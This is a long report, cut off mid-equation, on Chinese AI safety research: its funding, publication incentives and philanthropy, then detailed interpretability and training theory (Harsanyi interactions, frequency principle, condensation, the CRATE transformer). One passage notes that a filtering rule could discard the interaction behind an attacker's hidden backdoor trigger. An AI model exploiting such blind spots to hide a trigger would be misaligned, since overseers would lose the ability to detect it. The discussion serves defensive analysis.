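Local governments provide 66.1 per cent of public spending on science and technology, almost twice the central government's share. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the American safety organisation FAR.AI, identified six provincial-level governments with policies on large models or artificial general intelligence, including those of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. These policies mainly promote the industry, though they also provide for safety testing and international cooperation. The city of Beijing also pays for safety work directly, through a programme of seven laboratories for AI safety and governance.

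State-backed laboratories get long-term public support and have their own computing equipment, so they depend less on grants for single projects. Mercer reported Concordia AI's finding that Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-authored about one in ten Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. Many of the laboratory's co-authors work at universities, and access to its computers may matter to them as much as money, a benefit that would be hard to see in funding statistics.

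Companies pay for academic work mainly through joint centres, such as the one Alibaba is setting up in Wuhan, and through open grant competitions. Tencent and Ant Group, for instance, have each run a research fund with the China Computer Federation, the country's main professional society for computer scientists. These grants tend to be small and to address problems the company already has, such as fraud, privacy and harmful content. Professors who take them can get real data, and sometimes access to a deployed model, but have less freedom to choose the research question.

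### Conferences, rankings and careers

The same federation strongly influences where researchers publish. It issues a list of recommended international conferences and journals, ranked in classes A, B and C. The 2022 edition put NeurIPS and ICML, the main general conferences on machine learning, in class A, along with ACL for language and CVPR for computer vision. The federation describes the list as a recommendation and says it shouldn't be the sole basis for judging anyone's work.

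Many departments nevertheless use the list when they hire and promote staff, and some have required doctoral students to publish in a listed venue before they graduate. In 2019, Tsinghua stopped making publication a fixed condition for a doctorate, though its graduates still compete for jobs with people who have class A papers.

The list can't be the only reason Chinese researchers publish in English, because they kept submitting large numbers of papers to ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, which the 2022 edition left out. The people most likely to build on a new method read these conferences' papers, wherever they live. The conferences also decide on papers within months, while a journal can take a year or more. A good publication record there helps students who want a job at a technology company or a post abroad. Access to the conferences has become a subject of dispute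 because they matter so much to researchers' work and careers.

Chinese-language journals such as 计算机学报 (*Chinese Journal of Computers*) and 软件学报 (*Journal of Software*) also publish original research, but on fast-moving subjects they are most useful for long surveys. They also suit debates that matter mainly to Chinese readers, such as how to define terms or apply national standards. Someone who reads only English can follow most of the experiments but will miss much of the discussion about their purpose.

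The government has tried to strengthen journals published in China. In February 2020 the science ministry told evaluators to judge researchers by a few representative papers instead of counting publications, and said that in principle at least a third of those papers should be in domestic journals. Some of these journals are in English, so the rule doesn't necessarily lead to more papers in Chinese. The ministry also recognised talks at top conferences as high-quality output, so computer scientists could keep presenting their work there much as before.

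The World AI Conference in Shanghai is mainly a place for announcements and meetings. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes it as China's flagship AI event and a hub for workshops and policy dialogues. Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 conference, and President Xi Jinping attended for the first time in 2026. At the 2026 conference, Concordia AI launched a new version of its platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models and held a safety forum whose speakers included Yoshua Bengio and Zhou Bowen.

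The Beijing Academy of AI's annual conference is more technical. In June 2023 it held a forum on safety and alignment with speakers from leading Western laboratories and universities, when few Chinese groups worked on the subject. A talk at either event adds little to a researcher's publication record, but it can bring a topic to the attention of officials and senior professors, who decide what the next grant calls include.

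### How much do these incentives shape the topics?

Incentives may explain why attacks, tests and variants of RLHF make up a large share of Chinese research in this field, and why interpretability made up the small share that Concordia AI found in 2024. A new attack or safety test produces a clear numerical result, fits in a conference paper and takes a student less than a year. Explaining one model in depth takes longer and may not produce a numerical result.

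Western researchers submit to the same conferences, however, and their students are in as much of a hurry, so conference incentives alone can't explain a difference between Chinese and Western research. More likely explanations are factors that do differ, such as rules that reserve grants for senior staff, matching requirements, and the lack of other employers for people who want to work on unfashionable questions. No study has compared similar groups under different funding rules, so the effect of these rules on research topics remains conjecture.

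NSFC's plan is also unlikely to have driven the recent growth in safety papers. Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to Mercer. NSFC had already dropped the heading on AI security from the plan in January 2025, and it halved the funding it offered between the 2025 and 2026 rounds. Grants take years to produce papers, so the cuts may affect the count later. For now, the growth probably comes more from capable open-weight models and from money that universities and laboratories already had.

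### Philanthropy

In the United States and Britain, charitable donors pay for much of the safety research done outside companies. The largest, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), offered about $40 million in a single call for technical safety research in February 2025, more than NSFC's plan for explainable AI has offered in five years. These donors can support people with no university post or publications, and can pay for work that no conference would accept, such as a year of checking whether a method works.

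China has few such donors. Nick Corvino argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk on 5 October 2026 that independent safety researchers there have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. Concordia AI's 2026 report fits his account, since 20 of the 28 key research groups it listed were at universities. This is only indirect evidence, because a count of publishing groups would miss people who never found the money to start one.

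The shortage exists despite large charitable donations in China. EconoTimes cites an estimate that Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research. One per cent of that research money would be 146 million yuan, several times what NSFC's plan offers in a typical year. Companies gave more than three-quarters of the total, and they may prefer causes that the public and the government already recognise. If donors are funding Tsinghua's new safety hub, they would be an exception.

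Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. Under China's law on overseas NGOs, a foreign non-profit must either register an office or work through a Chinese partner on temporary projects. Money for temporary projects has to pass through the partner's bank account, with separate records. A 2023 amendment to the Charity Law also requires charitable work to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party. A university can meet these conditions much more easily than a few independent researchers, so foreign money for safety research would probably go to the same departments that already get state funding.

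## How does the game-theoretic account explain a network's output?

Zhang Quanshi's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University explains a neural network's output as a sum of effects, each produced by a particular set of input variables acting together. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a payoff among players who achieve more together than alone. Here the players are parts of the input, such as words or image patches, and the payoff is the network's score for one answer. The economist John Harsanyi published the basic formula in 1963. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) applied it to deep neural networks (DNNs). By 2024 the theory was based on more than 20 papers, according to *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024). NSFC, Shanghai's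 science foundation and Huawei have helped fund the work.

The group wants an explanation that accounts for the whole output and shows which variables act together. A single score per word can't do this, as the review containing "not good" showed. In *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation*, a talk about the group's research, Deng adds that popular attribution methods sometimes highlight the same part of a photograph of a cat and a dog, whichever animal the question is about.

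### Splitting an output into interactions

The researchers take one input and choose n variables in it. They mask a variable by replacing it with a baseline value that stands for its absence, such as the variable's average over the dataset. For any set T of these variables, v(T) is the network's output when only the variables in T are unmasked. For classifiers, they usually measure this output as log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label.

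The Harsanyi interaction of a set S is then

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over every T inside S,

where |S| is the number of variables in S. For a pair, this comes to v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅), the amount the two variables add together beyond what each adds alone. For larger sets, the alternating signs subtract everything that smaller sets already account for.

The sum of I(S) over every subset S of T equals v(T). For any subset L of T, v(L) appears in this sum once for each S that contains L and lies inside T, with a plus sign if S has an even number of variables outside L and a minus sign if it has an odd number. If T has m more variables than L, these signs add up to (1 − 1)^m, which is zero unless m is zero. Every term therefore cancels except v(T).

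Suppose a network scores a sentence with three words, and the researchers run it on all eight masked versions:

| Unmasked words | Output v | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 1, 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The interaction of words 1 and 2 is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. For all three words it is 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 − 0 = 0.5. Word 3 has no effect alone or with just one other word, but adds 0.5 when words 1 and 2 are both present. The four non-zero interactions add up to the full output of 1.5, and the three that don't involve word 3 add up to 1.0, the output when word 3 is masked.

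### Shapley values

The Shapley value is a standard way to give each variable one score. It adds the variables in every possible order and averages how much the output changes when a given variable arrives. Harsanyi proved that sharing each interaction equally among its members gives the same result. In the example:

- Word 1 gets 0.2 + 0.7/2 + 0.5/3 = 0.717.
- Word 2 gets 0.1 + 0.7/2 + 0.5/3 = 0.617.
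- Word 3 gets 0.5/3 = 0.167.

Averaging over the six orders gives the same score for word 3. The word adds 0.5 in the two orders where it comes last and nothing in the other four, so its average is (2 × 0.5)/6 = 0.167.

The three scores add up to 1.5, but they don't show how the words combined. A network that added 0.717, 0.617 and 0.167 for the three words, with no interactions, would get the same Shapley values. Ren and colleagues cite a related result by the group that 14 attribution methods can be built from interactions in a similar way. Attribution scores lose some of the information in the interactions, which is a good argument for computing the interactions first.

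### AND and OR interactions

The interactions above are AND interactions, which take effect only when every member of the set is present. In "sit down and take it easy", for example, "take", "it" and "easy" together push the output towards the meaning "calm down". Some words are interchangeable instead. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, use a review that describes a film as "boring and disappointing", where either word is enough to make the review negative. They define an OR interaction, for any non-empty S, as

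I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(N \ T), summed over every T inside S,

where N \ T means all the variables except those in T.

Suppose the output is −1 if either word is present and 0 if neither is. Describing this with AND interactions takes three terms: −1 for each word and +1 for the pair, to avoid counting the effect twice. A single OR interaction of −1 describes the same output. With ten interchangeable words, the AND description would take 1,023 terms.

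To use both AND and OR interactions, Li and Zhang split each output into two parts, ½v(T) + p(T) for AND and ½v(T) − p(T) for OR. They choose the numbers p(T) to make the sum of the absolute sizes of all the interactions as small as possible, which drives most of them towards zero. They also allow a small error in matching the output, because this shortens the list of interactions further.

### Why a few interactions might be enough

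Ten variables have 1,024 subsets, so the explanation is readable only if most interactions are negligible. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, a paper for the ICLR conference, proved a limit on the number of salient interactions, meaning those larger than a chosen threshold. The theorem has three conditions:

- **Bounded order:** the order of an interaction is the number of variables in it, and no interaction above some order M has any effect.
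- **Monotonicity:** the network's average output doesn't fall as more variables become visible. The average is over all masked inputs with the same number of visible variables.
- **Slow decline:** if the average output with m variables visible is ū(m), then for any smaller number m′, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p × ū(m), where p is a positive constant. With p = 1, for example, half of the variables must retain at least half of the average score. All scores here are measured from the output of the fully masked input.

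The proof uses the fact that each average output is a weighted sum of the total effects at each order, so limits on the averages also limit the totals. If the total effect at one order is limited and its positive and negative parts don't cancel, only a limited number of interactions at that order can be large. The limit on that number grows roughly as n to the power p, where n is the number of variables, instead of doubling with every extra variable.

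The theorem's weakness is that positive and negative interactions can cancel each other out. A hundred interactions of +1 and a hundred of −1 add up to zero, so there can be many interactions even when their total is small. The theorem's limit on the number of interactions rises as the share of the effects that survives cancellation falls, and the theorem doesn't determine how large that share will be.

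Ren and colleagues compared the limit with real counts on 1,000 sentences, choosing ten words from each as variables. They tested OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, two American language models, and Aquila-7B from the Beijing Academy of AI.

| Model | Sentences that met monotonicity | Average number of salient interactions | Average theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 293 |
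| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 184 |

The measured counts are better evidence than the theorem, because a limit of 293 interactions out of 1,024 still allows a long list. Sentences that broke the monotonicity condition also had few salient interactions, 43 to 80 on average, so the theorem doesn't cover every case in which the list is short. The condition on order excluded almost nothing in this comparison, because the researchers set M to 9, which with ten variables rules out only the interaction that involves all ten.

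Some tasks need a long list of interactions. If a network reports whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s, changing any digit can reverse the answer, whatever the others are. Ren and colleagues give this as a case where monotonicity fails and the interactions may not be sparse. They also list periodic functions, random noise in the output and OR relations among many variables.

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) keeps monotonicity but replaces the other two conditions with smoothness, which means that the average gain from revealing one more variable can't change abruptly. This removes the assumption that complex interactions are absent, which was the least satisfactory part of the old version. The new version is less complete as a proof, because the researchers generated 10,000 possible sequences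 of average outputs for each setting and reported a limit that covers 95 per cent of them. They also measured cancellation on real networks instead of deriving it.

The experiments covered image classifiers, a network for 3D scans and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, with no clear trend by model size. The 100 largest interactions reproduced the outputs on all masked versions of an input with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is an exact match. The extraction method favours short lists of interactions, but it couldn't compress a table of 1,024 unrelated random scores this well, so the short lists reflect a real regularity in how the networks respond to masking.

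### Do interactions carry over to other inputs and networks?

A short list could still be an accident of one input. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (ICML 2023), Li and Zhang warned that I(S) might be "just a mathematical transformation" and not something the network had learned. They reasoned that learned patterns should be few, recur across inputs and across networks trained for the same task, and consistently favour one answer.

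They tested these predictions on small networks trained on tabular data, on image classifiers from LeNet to ResNet-44, and on PointNet and PointNet++, which classify 3D objects. The tasks included recognising the digit 3, glasses on faces, and motorbikes made up of labelled parts.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | About 20 to 80 salient interactions per input |
| Transfer across inputs | A list of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60 to 80 per cent of the salient ones in a category |
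| Transfer across networks | 50 to 95 per cent of one network's salient interactions also appeared in another; under 5 per cent for randomly chosen sets |
| Discrimination | An interaction usually pushed in the same direction on more than 80 per cent of the inputs where it was salient |

Transfer between networks is the most convincing result, because random sets provide a comparison and the larger interactions transferred best. The discrimination score calls for more caution. It counts whichever direction is more common, so it can't fall below 50 per cent, and an interaction that is salient on only one input automatically scores 100 per cent. Li and Zhang reduced the second problem by giving more weight to frequent interactions.

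They also tried to make the effect disappear by giving training examples wrong labels or adding noise to the inputs. The interactions then transferred less well and became less consistent. In another test, they made every bird blue and every background red. The networks then relied much less on combinations of image patches, presumably because colour alone was enough. These results are evidence against the idea that the formula produces meaningful-looking patterns from any network.

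Transfer across inputs also depends on the variables meaning the same thing in each input. The front wheel is the same part on every motorbike, and a table column always holds the same measurement, but the words in two sentences rarely correspond in this way. The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with nine labelled parts of faces and motorbikes. A list of 100 interactions covered 83 per cent of the salient ones for faces with glasses and 69 per cent for motorbikes. Nine variables allow only about 1,000 possible AND and OR interactions, so the list contained roughly a tenth of them.

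### Simple interactions, generalisation and robustness

The group uses the order of interactions, meaning the number of variables in each, to explain when a network will work on new data. Zhang and colleagues split a set of training images in half and trained a VGG-16 image classifier on each half. They counted an interaction in one network as generalisable if it was also salient, with the same sign, in the other. More than 70 per cent of the effect of single variables met this test, compared with about 33 per cent of the effect of six-variable interactions.

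Training seems to go through two phases. The network first strengthens simple interactions and weakens complex ones, then the complex ones grow again. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) reports that these phases coincide with changes in the gap between the network's training loss and test loss. A widening gap is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new data. If the link is reliable, developers could see which patterns a network is memorising and when it starts.

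Complex interactions are also less stable under noise. In *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts*, Liu, Deng and colleagues approximate an interaction by a product with one factor for each variable. If r is the size of random noise relative to the distance between a variable and its baseline, the variance of the simplest such product is (1 + r²)^k − 1 for k variables. With r = 0.5, the variance is 0.25 for one variable, 2.05 for five and 8.3 for ten. When they added noise to images and tabular data, the variance of the measured interactions grew roughly exponentially with the number of variables, as predicted.

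Part of the difference between simple and complex interactions may come from how they are measured. An interaction of order k combines 2^k outputs, so small independent errors in those outputs add up. Chen and colleagues proved that the variance from such errors doubles with each extra variable, and they now estimate a small error term and remove it. Two networks are also more likely to share simple interactions by chance, because ten variables allow only ten interactions of order one but 252 of order five. Comparing the observed overlap with the overlap expected by chance at each order would make the claim about generalisation much stronger.

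The link to robustness is less direct. Deng says that attacks on networks mainly disrupt complex interactions. The noise results fit this claim, but Liu and colleagues added random disturbances rather than the worst-case ones an attacker would choose. The group's earlier papers on attacks mostly used a related measure, the multi-order interaction, which Ren and colleagues say is composed of Harsanyi interactions. Those papers therefore support the claim about Harsanyi interactions only indirectly.

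### Language models in 2026

The group has recently asked whether different language models rely on the same interactions. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, compared about 15 open-weight models in pairs. They gave both models in a pair the same prompt, chose a next word that both rated highly, and used ten words of the prompt as variables. They counted an interaction as shared if both models had it with the same sign. In one prompt, "strong" and "spatial" together raised the score for the next word "variation" by 0.87.

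For each prediction, the models shared 2 to 22 interactions and had 58 to 78 that they didn't share. The shared ones were stronger and simpler, while many of the others cancelled each other out. By Lou and colleagues' measure, shared interactions accounted for 61 to 77 per cent of the score in the more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B. The percentages were lower for older models such as BERT-large.

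That measure overstates agreement because it adds up the positive and negative effects before comparing them. Suppose a model has one shared effect of +1 and two others of +5 and −4.5. The shared part would count as 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67 per cent, although the unshared effects are much larger. Choosing a word that both models rate highly also favours agreement, and the extraction procedure may do so too, since it follows work by Chen and colleagues designed to bring out shared interactions. None of this explains why newer models agree more than older ones. Newer models may have been capable enough to learn similar patterns, or they may have learned them because they trained on much of the same text.

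Lou and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the prediction of a single word, not a long answer or chain of reasoning. They also left out larger models and closed frontier models because of the cost. The largest models they tested had about 14 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

Other papers use the method to study changes to a model or its prompt. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) applies it to pruning, which removes parameters to make a model smaller. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) examines why small changes to a prompt alter the output. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) examines supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on sample answers. These uses are promising because comparing two versions of a model using the same variables and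 baselines avoids some of the problems with interpreting a single list.

### How much depends on the researchers' choices?

The researchers first have to limit the number of variables, because an exact calculation needs the network's output for every subset of them. A 100-word prompt has about 10^30 subsets, so they select ten or so words or group the input into larger parts. For image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues divided an early layer's activations into 25 blocks and used the ten most active ones as variables. The other 15 stayed visible throughout, so the explanation doesn't show how they interact with the ten.

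One solution is to build a network that is easier to explain. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes a design that computes exact Shapley values in a single run and limits how many interactions the network can learn. This design doesn't help with a model already trained in the usual way. Another approach uses sparsity to find the large interactions without testing every subset. Lou and colleagues cite SPEX, a method of this kind for language models.

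The baseline values, which stand for absent inputs, matter just as much. For example, a network that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, outputs 1. With a baseline of 0, the whole output comes from the interaction between the two inputs. With a baseline of 0.5, the fully masked output, the individual effect of each input and their interaction each contribute 0.25. Changing only the baseline therefore changes whether the inputs appear to matter separately as well as together.

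Ren and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that sparsity depends partly on the baselines and that choosing the best ones was an open problem. They started from average values and adjusted them within a small range to shorten the list of interactions. This makes the explanation easier to read, but a shorter list isn't necessarily closer to what the network does. Masking can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a motorbike with all the points of its front wheel moved to the centre of the object. Some interactions may then describe how the network reacts to strange inputs rather than how it handled the original one.

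The choice of variables affects which interactions count as simple. The idiom "raining cats and dogs" is an interaction of order four if each word is a variable, but of order one if the whole phrase is. Liu and colleagues note that people recognise a large ball as easily as a small one, while a network that checks the colour of every pixel needs a far more complex interaction for the large ball. They conclude that interactions don't match human concepts. Claims that simple interactions generalise better therefore apply to a particular choice of variables, and researchers should check them with other choices.

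Even with the variables and baselines fixed, the list of interactions isn't unique, because there are many ways to divide an output between AND and OR interactions. Chen and colleagues describe a small logical function exactly in two ways, first with three AND interactions and one OR interaction, then with six AND interactions. They also analysed one sentence twice with the same BERT language model, changing only the starting values of the calculation that divides the output. The two lists of the 100 largest interactions overlapped by 21 per cent. This inconsistency is the most serious practical problem with the method.

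The proposed remedy is to analyse several networks together and favour interactions that appear in all of them. In tests on language models and image classifiers, the resulting lists of interactions agreed much better across networks but were slightly less sparse. However, the explanation of one network now depends on which others researchers analyse with it.

### Are interactions the network's own concepts?

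The group often calls interactions "symbolic concepts" that the network encodes. An exact match between the interactions and the outputs doesn't support this claim, because the match holds for any function, including a table of random numbers. Chen and colleagues agree that matching the outputs doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

The method can miss intermediate steps in a network's computation, as two tiny networks show. Each has three inputs, which are 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is masked, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Network A computes σ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). Network B first computes σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only when the first two words are both present, and then σ(σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + x₃ − 1). Both networks output 1 when all three words are present and 0 otherwise, so both have a single AND interaction of 1 among the three words. Only B contains a detector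 for the first two words, and a researcher would have to examine its activations to find it.

Zhang and colleagues reply that interactions belong to the network as a whole, not to particular neurons. They add that interactions transfer between models in a way that individual neurons don't. This is a good reason to use interactions when comparing networks with different designs. But shared interactions don't show that networks compute their answers in the same way, since A and B share their only interaction yet compute differently. The 2026 paper describes the method more modestly than the phrase "symbolic concepts" suggests. It says the method projects whatever patterns the network uses onto the space of interactions, and that the result is "not fully equivalent" to the network's true function.

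Chen and colleagues would treat only the interactions shared by several networks as faithful concepts, and regard the rest as possible signs of overfitting. That rule works well for finding what networks generally learn about a task, but it is risky for safety work, which often aims to find what is wrong with one particular model. If an attacker had planted a hidden trigger in one network, the interaction behind it would probably be missing from the others, and the rule would discard it as possible overfitting.

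## What do the mathematical and brain-inspired theories explain?

The interaction theory explains one trained network at a time. Other groups look for laws that hold for neural networks in general, or design networks to be understandable from the start. Zhi-Qin John Xu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University study how networks change during training. Ma Yi, now at the University of Hong Kong, and his American colleagues derive a transformer from a mathematical objective. Researchers at Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences want to add explicit knowledge or brain-inspired mechanisms to neural networks.

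### The frequency principle

Neural networks usually learn the slow variation in a pattern before the fast variation. *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (Xu, Zhang and Xiao, 2018) called this the frequency principle. "Frequency" here means how rapidly the correct output changes as the input changes, not how much fine detail an image contains.

In a simple example from *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a network with one hidden layer on 201 points from the curve sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x, the sum of three equally tall waves. During training, they split the network's output into waves and compared each with the target. The network matched sin x very quickly, sin 3x much more slowly and sin 5x last. Its output therefore started as a plain sine wave and gained ripples later.

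This happens because common activation functions are smooth. A unit that computes tanh(wx) with a small weight w produces a gently bending curve with very little fast variation. Small changes to the weights therefore correct errors that vary slowly much more than errors that vary quickly. Xu and colleagues proved this for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, for nearly all sufficiently small weights. Judging by its title, the 2019 paper *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* extended the analysis to deeper networks.

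Western researchers Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) described the same effect in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, posted less than two weeks before Xu's paper, and called it spectral bias. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) adds the prediction that the time needed to learn a wave grows with the square of its frequency, so sin 5x should take 25 times as long to learn as sin x.

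Testing the principle on images is harder because a full frequency analysis of thousands of pixels is impractical. Xu and colleagues averaged the labels of similar images to get the slow part of the target, and treated the remainder as the fast part. The error in the slow part fell faster in tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, including tests of the VGG-16 classifier. Fridovich-Keil (2021) also found the same bias in modern classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in *Spectral Bias in Practice*.

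The principle also predicts where networks will fail. Xu and colleagues trained a network to multiply ten numbers, each either 1 or −1. Flipping the sign of any number flips the sign of the product, so the target function consists almost entirely of high frequencies. After training on 200 of the 1,024 possible combinations, the network had learned a function that differed from the true one at almost every frequency.

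However, Zhai (2025) showed in *Is the Frequency Principle always valid?* that a network can learn fast variation first from some starting points or with some patterns of error, and called the principle "a tendency rather than a rule". *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training, raises the possibility that networks simply learn common patterns first, and that slow variation is more common in real data. This could explain some of the results on photographs, but not the result on the three sine waves, which were equally tall.

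The most useful part for safety is the link to attacks, because a tiny change to an image can alter a network's answer if its output varies quickly around that image. Fridovich-Keil found that changes to training that improved accuracy tended to produce networks with faster variation overall but slower variation near the examples, so slower variation overall doesn't necessarily make a network safer. The principle describes the order in which a network learns, and a fully trained network can still be easy to attack. The principle is also harder to apply to language models, because there is no obvious way to change a word by a tiny amount.

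### Condensation

Xu's group also studies condensation, in which the neurons of a layer align into a few groups during training. Neurons in the same group respond to the same pattern, so a wide layer behaves like a much narrower one. Suppose one neuron computes σ(x₁ + 2x₂), another computes σ(2x₁ + 4x₂), and the next layer multiplies their outputs by 3 and 1. The second output is always twice the first, so a single neuron with an output weight of 5 could replace both.

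Condensation depends on the size of the initial random weights. Developers usually draw them with a standard deviation of d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to the layer and γ is 0.5. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, that gives 0.022, while γ = 1 gives 0.0005, about 45 times smaller. In very wide two-layer networks, large initial weights barely change during training relative to their size, while small ones change a great deal and the neurons condense.

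Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, describe how neurons usually gather into a few groups early in training, then split into more as the network fits finer detail. The researchers measured alignment by the angle between the neurons' weights. In ResNet-18, an image classifier trained in the usual way, they found clear condensation in the last convolutional layer but much less in the first. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, encourages condensation.

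Xu and colleagues think condensation helps a network learn rules instead of memorising examples. In one test, a small transformer had to apply two simple arithmetic operations in sequence, each drawn from a set of four. The researchers left two of the 16 possible ordered pairs out of training. With large starting weights, the model only memorised the training examples. With smaller ones, it handled new numbers but not the missing pairs, and with the smallest it solved those pairs too. The neurons also became more condensed as the starting weights got smaller, which suggests that condensation helped but doesn't show that it caused the improvement.

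Two papers from outside this line of experiments help show when the effect occurs. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, found that a short period of training decides whether a transformer memorises or learns a rule. The window didn't appear in modular arithmetic, so its timing depends on the task. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) examines a network with 200 neurons and four training points. The network fitted the points within about 450 passes through the data, but its neurons kept condensing for tens of thousands more, and its error on new data fell late. A network that has stopped improving on its training data may therefore still be changing in ways that affect how well it handles new data.

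### Do small starting weights help language models?

*Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) combined smaller starting weights with stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores rose from 21.8 to 40.2 for a model with 0.9 billion parameters and from 52.8 to 63.8 for one with 2.4 billion.

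The larger model is weak evidence about the effect of starting weights, because γ rose only from 0.5 to 0.58 while weight decay increased tenfold. The researchers had to keep γ low because smaller starting weights made training less stable as models grew.

Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, tested starting weights more directly. Moving from γ = 0.5 to γ = 1 lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. They traced the lost benefit to two parts of the standard design:

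- **Normalisation:** each layer rescales its activations using their average size plus a small constant. When the activations were very small, the constant dominated and hid the difference in starting weights. Reducing it from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹² lowered the loss by about 0.038.
- **Attention:** small starting weights made the model pay too much attention to the first token. Adding gates that control each attention head's output lowered the loss by another 0.047.

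The same changes barely affected the model with ordinary starting weights. The researchers estimated that, with the changes in place, small starting weights helped as much as making the model 79 per cent larger. But performance got worse when γ went above 1. As predicted, the weights first condensed into a few directions and then spread out again.

These models were still weak. The improved 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 27.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. The results are therefore good evidence that the theory can improve training at this size, but they are little evidence of how it would affect frontier models.

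They explain even less about safety. The closest measure in either paper is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Both 2025 models scored about three points higher on it, but neither paper tested whether the models resist jailbreaks or refuse harmful requests. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) notes that favouring rules may weaken memorisation. That might make a model less likely to repeat private text from its training data, but it could also make the model forget useful facts. A model that reasons better isn't necessarily safer, since it could also be better at carrying out harmful requests.

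### The white-box transformer

Ma's group starts from a mathematical objective and derives a network that optimises it. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design, called CRATE. Everyone credited on the paper, including Ma, gave an American affiliation, so the programme began as American work and gained a Chinese base through Ma's post in Hong Kong.

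The goal uses the coding rate, an estimate of how many bits it takes to store each token's activations to a chosen precision. If Z is a table with one column of d numbers for each of N tokens, and ε is the allowed error, then

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/Nε²) ZZᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. Similar tokens are cheaper to store. For example, take two tokens with two numbers each and set d/Nε² to 3. The tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a coding rate of 2 bits, while two copies of (1, 0) have a rate of 1.4.

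CRATE should sort tokens into groups, each lying in its own small subspace, such as a line or plane. Let Rᶜ be the sum of the coding rates after projecting the tokens onto each subspace. The objective, called sparse rate reduction, is to maximise

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀,

where ‖Z‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries and λ sets how much they cost. The first term keeps the tokens varied, the second makes each group compact, and the third favours simple descriptions.

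If the subspaces in the example are the two axes, R − Rᶜ is 0.68 for the different tokens and 0.40 for the identical ones, so the different tokens score higher on the objective. Rotating the different tokens by 45 degrees leaves R − Rᶜ unchanged but gives them four non-zero entries instead of two, so the third term gives the unrotated tokens a higher score.

### How each layer follows from the objective

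Each CRATE layer carries out one small step towards this goal. The first half reduces Rᶜ by moving the activations a short way down its slope. The exact calculation requires inverting a large matrix, so Yu and colleagues replaced it with an approximation:

(UₖᵀZ) softmax((UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ)).

Here Uₖ describes the kth subspace, and softmax turns the similarities between tokens into positive weights that add up to 1. Each token moves towards similar tokens in the same subspace. This is almost the same as ordinary attention, except that Uₖ replaces the separate query, key and value matrices.

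The second half makes the activations sparse. If Y is the result of the first half, the layer computes

σ(Y + ηDᵀ(Y − DY) − ηλ),

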